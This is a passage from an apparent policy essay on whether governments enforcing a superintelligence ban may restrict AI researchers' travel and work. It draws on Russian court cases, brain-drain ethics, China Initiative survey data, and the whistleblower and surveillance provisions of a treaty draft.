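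The US Constitution has no general emergency exception of this kind. *Kent* left open the possibility of stricter travel limits in wartime and cited the *Korematsu* decision of 1944, which allowed the government to force Japanese Americans from their homes. The Supreme Court repudiated *Korematsu* in 2018, so a government lawyer would be unwise to rely on it.

### Safeguards that the cases require

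The Russian cases show in detail what a restriction needs, because officials and courts there failed at almost every stage.

| Safeguard | What went wrong in Russia | What a law should require |
|---|---|---|
| Individual assessment | Courts checked whether information was still secret and ignored a dying parent | Officials consider what the person knows, how useful it still is, the proposed work and any family need |
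| Fixed term | Contracts gave a maximum of five years but no actual length, and officials extended Soltysyak's ban past its legal end | Each order has an end date, and renewal needs new evidence |
| Reasons | A commission upheld Bartik's ban in a letter that did not explain why | The person receives written reasons that are specific enough to answer |
| Independent appeal | The commission gave applicants no part in its proceedings, and by 2005 it had stopped meeting and then closed | A court can examine the evidence, cancel the order and decide by a deadline |

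American law requires less on some of these points, since Agee's hearing could come after he had lost his passport. A treaty for many countries should follow the stricter European standard, because German and French courts might otherwise refuse to apply the treaty. Some of the evidence would be secret, because the government would have to describe the methods it was trying to protect. In terrorism cases, Britain lets a security-cleared lawyer see the secret evidence on the person's behalf. The person must still be told enough of the case to answer it.

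A signed contract does not replace these safeguards. Russia argued in *Berkovich* that its employees had agreed to the travel ban and received extra pay. The judges replied that the employees could not negotiate the standard contract, that the extra pay stopped when they left their jobs, and that consent could not justify a restriction with no link to its aim. A laboratory that asks researchers to accept later limits in return for access to controlled research should state how long the limits will last and pay the researchers while they apply.

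A redraft of the second clause could combine these points:

> A court may order a named person not to do restricted research for an employer in a non-participant state unless they have a licence. The order does not restrict travel. The government must show that the person has unpublished knowledge that would significantly help that state, and that no milder measure would be enough. The order must give reasons and end within two years. The licensing office must answer an application within 30 days, and the person may appeal against a refusal.

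## Weighing the cost to researchers and to science

A restriction that a court would uphold can still be unfair to the people it covers, or do more harm to science than it prevents. Philosophers have debated the fairness of such limits mostly in the case of doctors and nurses who leave poor countries. The best measurements of the harm to science come from the United States, where a campaign against Chinese espionage frightened many scientists who never faced charges.

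### Doctors who leave poor countries

Ghana trained 250 nurses in 2000 and lost 500 to emigration (Blake and Brock 2016, *Justice, Fairness, and the Brain Drain*). The philosophers Gillian Brock and Michael Blake disagree in *Debating Brain Drain* (2015) about whether a government may make such workers stay.

Brock argues that a poor state may sometimes delay graduates who want to emigrate. The state must respect human rights, have spent scarce public money on their training, and have good evidence that their departure leaves basic needs unmet. It must also have told students, before they accepted a place, that such a condition would apply. It could then require graduates to work in the country for a short period, such as a year, or tax them for several years after they left. Nobody would have to stay if that meant an unreasonable sacrifice.

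Blake thinks a state may not hold them at all, except perhaps in an extreme emergency. He imagines Malawi refusing to let a visiting Japanese doctor go home until she has treated patients for a year. Most people would call that wrong, however many lives she saved. Blake thinks it is equally wrong to hold a Malawian doctor, who would also lose control of her own life for other people's benefit. He adds that governments with the power to stop people from leaving will look for reasons to use it. The policy might also backfire, because fewer people may study medicine if a degree no longer offers a way abroad.

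The political theorist Anna Stilz addresses the same problem in a 2016 chapter, "Is There an Unqualified Right to Leave?" According to Sharp's *The Right to Emigrate* (2023), Stilz bases the right to leave on people's interest in developing their "moral powers", John Rawls's term for a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue one's own idea of a good life. Sharp also cites Stilz for the point that people who emigrate may still have obligations to the state they left.

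If so, a state could let researchers leave and still hold them to some duties. A doctor abroad could pay a tax that helped to train a replacement, but no payment from an AI researcher could make up for helping to build superintelligence. The researcher should instead have a duty not to do the banned work abroad, which a conduct ban enforces.

Sharp also argues that the right to leave should be protected because it makes people less vulnerable to those who govern them. This reason is stronger under a superintelligence ban because it would give governments new powers over scientists.

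### When the danger is to everyone

Blake's comparison with forced labour mostly does not apply to AI researchers, because a coalition enforcing a ban would only want them to refrain from certain work, whereas Ghana wants its nurses to work.

*Emigration in a Time of Cholera* (Oberman 2016), the closest philosophical treatment of this situation, compares limits on emigration to quarantine. Oberman argues that a government may restrict the right to leave to prevent severe harm, if the restriction is necessary, effective and proportionate. If the purpose is to make skilled workers help their compatriots, the workers must also have a duty to help and a duty to stay in the country to do it. A restriction that only requires researchers to avoid endangering others would not depend on either duty.

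In *Ethics, Politics, and Emigration*, a reply to Oberman, Blake (2016) argues that a moral duty is not enough to justify coercion, and that the government must offer reasons the coerced person could accept. Laws against assault meet this standard because everyone, including the attacker, has a body to protect. By the same reasoning, a rule against building superintelligence could be acceptable even to the researchers it restricts, since they too would die in the catastrophe it is meant to prevent.

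Many AI researchers would answer that there will be no catastrophe. Governments often restrict people who dispute a risk, such as drivers who think they can drive safely after several drinks, but accident statistics support that restriction. Oberman puts the burden of proof on the government and concludes that the evidence on medical emigration is too uncertain to justify restrictions. There is even less evidence on how much a few departing AI researchers would add to a foreign programme.

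The comparison with quarantine is also limited. People with cholera can infect others without choosing to, but an AI researcher on holiday in a non-participant state endangers nobody. An exit control would therefore restrict people for what they might later decide to do. Even if a fifth of AI researchers wanted to move to such a state, an exit bar would restrict four people who did not want to move for each one who did. A fifth is the share of Russian scientists in Ball and Gerber's survey who would consider such a move.

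### What researchers owe for their choice of work

Brock's argument relies heavily on public investment, so it is weaker for AI. Private companies paid for much of what frontier researchers know, and many of those researchers grew up and studied in other countries.

A better argument is that these researchers helped create the danger and earned a great deal by doing so. This seems a fair reason to ask them to give up restricted research and report their jobs. But it applies at least as strongly to executives and investors, who often gained more but whom a limit based on technical knowledge would not cover. It hardly applies to someone who joined a laboratory to make its systems safer. Researchers' contribution to the danger is therefore a poor guide to whom a limit should cover, and their technical knowledge is a better one.

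Most of these researchers also took their jobs without warning of later limits, so restricting them would fail Brock's test. Oberman thinks prior agreement makes a restriction easier to justify but isn't essential, since nobody asks infected people to consent to quarantine. A legislature could accept Oberman's view and still treat the lack of warning as a good reason to compensate the researchers.

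Carens, in *Expanding the Brain Drain Debate*, wants the discussion to include the duties of rich states that attract skilled workers. An employer that hires someone for banned research is at least as responsible as the person who accepts the job. A coalition could impose sanctions on that employer without restricting anyone's travel.

### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage. In universities it mostly pursued scientists who had failed to disclose ties to Chinese institutions. Officials openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged about two dozen (Xie, Lin and colleagues, *Caught in the Crossfire*, 2022). In January 2021 agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors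 dropped all the charges a year after his arrest, and the department ended the initiative in February 2022 (*When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*).

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Want to contribute to American leadership in science and technology | 89% |
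| Do not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Worry about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Have thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| Want to avoid applying for federal grants (asked of people who had held one) | 45% |
| Are afraid to conduct research | 42% |

These figures are probably too high. The survey team did not draw a random sample, and they warn that frightened people may have been more likely to respond. Among those who felt unsafe, nearly as many blamed anti-Asian violence as government investigations. But 84% of the people who wanted to avoid grants feared legal liability for a mistake on a form, a direct effect of how prosecutors had behaved.

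Scientists who consider leaving also do not always leave. Xie and colleagues estimated from publication records that the number of junior scientists returning to China each year was four to five times its 2005–2010 level by 2018, and five to six times by 2021, except in the life sciences. Most of the increase therefore came before the initiative could have had much effect, while China was investing heavily in research. Those who returned were a very small share of all Chinese-origin scientists in the United States, but they included Song-Chun Zhu, a leading AI researcher who left the University of California, Los Angeles, and now heads an AI institute at Peking University.

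In a newer study, *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) matched 6,926 scientists in the United States who had often published with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors came only from other countries. Before 2019 the groups stopped publishing at about the same rate. By the end of 2021, 92% of those with Chinese co-authors were still publishing, compared with 95% of the others, a difference of roughly 200 people. The scientists with Chinese co-authors also received 17.5% less federal funding a year than they otherwise would have.

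Many scientists changed research topics, which helped some recover the funding they had lost. Changing topics did not protect scientists of Asian descent, junior scientists or people in the most sensitive fields. The study cannot fully separate the effects of political tension from those of the pandemic, which may have disrupted work with China more than work with other countries. Still, the result suggests that an AI researcher who moved into medical imaging under a ban, as the government wanted, might remain under suspicion.

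Medical research has suffered similar damage. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examines investigations by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. After the investigations began, scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues published less in the life sciences, and their papers had less influence. Two of the twelve scientists interviewed had lost access to NIH funding for several years.

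In *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022), the editor-in-chief of the Science journals, found "scant evidence" that the initiative's results justified the harm. Thorp speaks for scientists, and the government could reply that nobody can count the thefts the initiative deterred. But few of the prosecutions held up, and the fear spread to people who had not been accused. According to *Pandora's Box*, the NIH director later acknowledged the harm and promised to repair relations with the affected scientists. This may reassure those who stayed, but it is unlikely to bring back those who have already set up laboratories in China.

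The initiative did not forbid anyone to leave the country. A superintelligence ban that restricted researchers could cause the same fear, in addition to the direct harm from the restriction.

### Costs particular to AI

A limit would also restrict safety researchers, whom a coalition needs. They study how to make AI systems do what their makers intend, and many can train advanced models because they have to test their ideas on them. A list based on technical knowledge or past employers would include them. The earlier treaty draft on If Anyone Builds It would exempt safety evaluations from its training limits, but the exemptions cover projects, not people. Scher and colleagues suggest that the ban might end only after safety research had a years-long record of success. If restrictions slowed that research, they would prolong the ban and its other drawbacks.

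People may also leave before a rule takes effect. In July 1961, the month before the Berlin Wall went up, about 30,000 people left East Germany, nearly twice the monthly average for 1960. Many of them feared that the border was about to close. A superintelligence ban would give even more warning, because governments would negotiate it for months or years.

An exit bar could drive out more researchers than it stops from leaving. Suppose 15 of the roughly 150 people critical to frontier AI would move to a non-participant state if there were no limit. If a bar stopped 10 of them, but the prospect of it drove out 12 others before it began, the coalition would lose 17 people instead of 15.

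A conduct ban gives researchers less reason to rush abroad, because it would still apply to them after they moved. Payments give them a reason to stay. A sudden travel freeze would also prevent a rush, but only by denying them the advance notice that fairness requires. A government should not attribute every departure to the ban, because about a quarter of scientists trained in the United States eventually leave anyway, according to *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025).

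The number of newcomers a limit would deter is harder to estimate. In the survey by Xie and colleagues, 86% thought that recruiting top foreign students had become more difficult over the previous five years. Yet *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) counted 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States and found that about half had started after 2018. Their number had grown by around 10% a year since 2000. A group growing at that rate doubles in a little over seven years, so recruitment seems to have continued at its usual pace. But the count leaves out people who had already left or never came, and new professors began their training long before the initiative.

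A ban would deliberately discourage people from entering frontier research. The loss would come from people also avoiding neighbouring fields. A student who feared years of monitoring might choose finance, where nobody would track them, over AI safety or inspection work.

Officials would probably also suspect people because of their nationality, since they can easily see where a researcher was born but rarely know what that person intends. Chinese-born researchers in the United States could come under suspicion even if China had joined the ban, and citizens of non-participant states would face more.

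### Whistleblowers under surveillance

The MIRI draft relies on whistleblowers being free to flee, but it would also have inspectors monitor researchers' jobs. These are compatible in principle, because a record of where people work does not stop them from travelling, but whether they conflict in practice depends on who sees the record.

Suppose an engineer in China discovers that the government is conducting a secret, illegal training run. Because the home state may oversee inspectors' interviews, the engineer might have to report the run in front of that government.

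The engineer could write to the treaty's technical body instead. One paragraph of Article X requires that body to protect whistleblowers' identities and to disclose them only when strictly necessary. Another requires it to give the United States and China "all information it receives or generates" without filtering or withholding anything. Under a literal reading of the second paragraph, the body would have to send the engineer's report to Beijing. The draft allows anonymous reports, but if only twenty people knew about the training run, the details in a report could reveal who wrote it.

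Escape would be difficult too. Article X protects people who provide information, so it is unclear whether it covers someone who has decided to report but has not yet. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that refugee law may need an amendment before AI whistleblowers reliably qualify for asylum. If China kept its current limits on relatives' travel, the engineer might also have to leave family behind.

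Drafters could fix much of this:

- The duty to share information should exclude anything that could identify a whistleblower.
- Inspectors should interview many researchers routinely and in private, so that a meeting does not single anyone out.
- Protection should begin when a person tries to make a report.
- The monitoring should record employment but not travel.

With those changes, monitoring could even help whistleblowers. Inspectors who knew where an engineer worked would notice if the engineer lost the job or disappeared soon after an interview.

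### MIRI's reply on authoritarianism

Scher and colleagues address the objection that their plan would enable authoritarian government. They accept that a state could abuse some of its powers, but argue that an unchecked race to superintelligence is much more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control it, with little public oversight and unrivalled economic and military power. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research, and that narrow powers, transparency and control by several states could limit abuse.

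This is a good argument for preventing superintelligence, at least for readers who think somebody might manage to control one. It is a much weaker argument for tracking researchers. A coalition could limit chips and training runs without tracking anybody, so a legislature needs to compare a ban that includes tracking with one that does not.

Tracking researchers might still prevent a wider intrusion. If secret research made AI much cheaper to train, governments might eventually have to monitor home computers, which would intrude on far more people than a register of several thousand researchers. But tracking would help only if it exposed secret research, and Scher and colleagues doubt that inspectors would notice a few people working with ordinary hardware.

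The proposed safeguards also protect states better than individuals. Under Article XI only a participant state can raise a complaint, so a researcher whose own government misused the records would need a foreign government to take up the case. The United States and China might each ignore the other's abuses to preserve the agreement. It is not very reassuring that governments already have such powers, since American prosecutors used existing laws in the China Initiative. A ban could last for decades, and Russia's travel bans show how such a power can come to cover new groups. The draft requires a review conference every three years, but it does not require tracking to end if nobody can show that it is still useful.

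### Who pays, and what can be put right

| Limit | Who bears the cost | How heavy it is | Whether a government can undo or compensate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit control | Everyone on the list, including people who would never have moved, and their families | Heavy, because it affects family life as well as work | It can lift the bar and pay damages, but cannot give back years apart |
| Knowledge licence | Mostly foreign staff and their employers | Moderate: people lose projects or jobs but can travel | It can restore access, though careers may have suffered |
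| Conduct ban | People who want to do restricted research | Light for most, heavy for those with no other career they value | It can pay for retraining, but cannot give back time in prison |
| Denial recruitment or pay | Taxpayers | Light for researchers who are free to refuse | It can end the payments with fair notice |
| No limit on people | The public, if someone who leaves brings superintelligence closer | Probably nothing in most cases, and catastrophic in the worst | It can add a limit later, but cannot take back knowledge that has left |

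Having no limit and imposing an exit control can both cause irreversible harm. The harm from an exit control is nearly certain and falls on identifiable people, while the harm from having no limit is very unlikely in any single case but could fall on everyone. A conduct ban is easier to correct than either, provided that officials warn people before prosecuting them.

Compensation could offset some of the harm. Blake thinks a government must compensate people if it takes away their right to leave in an emergency. Oberman disagrees, because a poor country may need the money for something more urgent, such as medical care. A coalition led by the United States and China could not make that argument. At $1 million per person per year, compensation would cost $300 million for a two-year limit on 150 people and $25 billion for a five-year bar on all 5,000 technical staff. If the law required these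 payments, officials would have a good reason to restrict fewer people.
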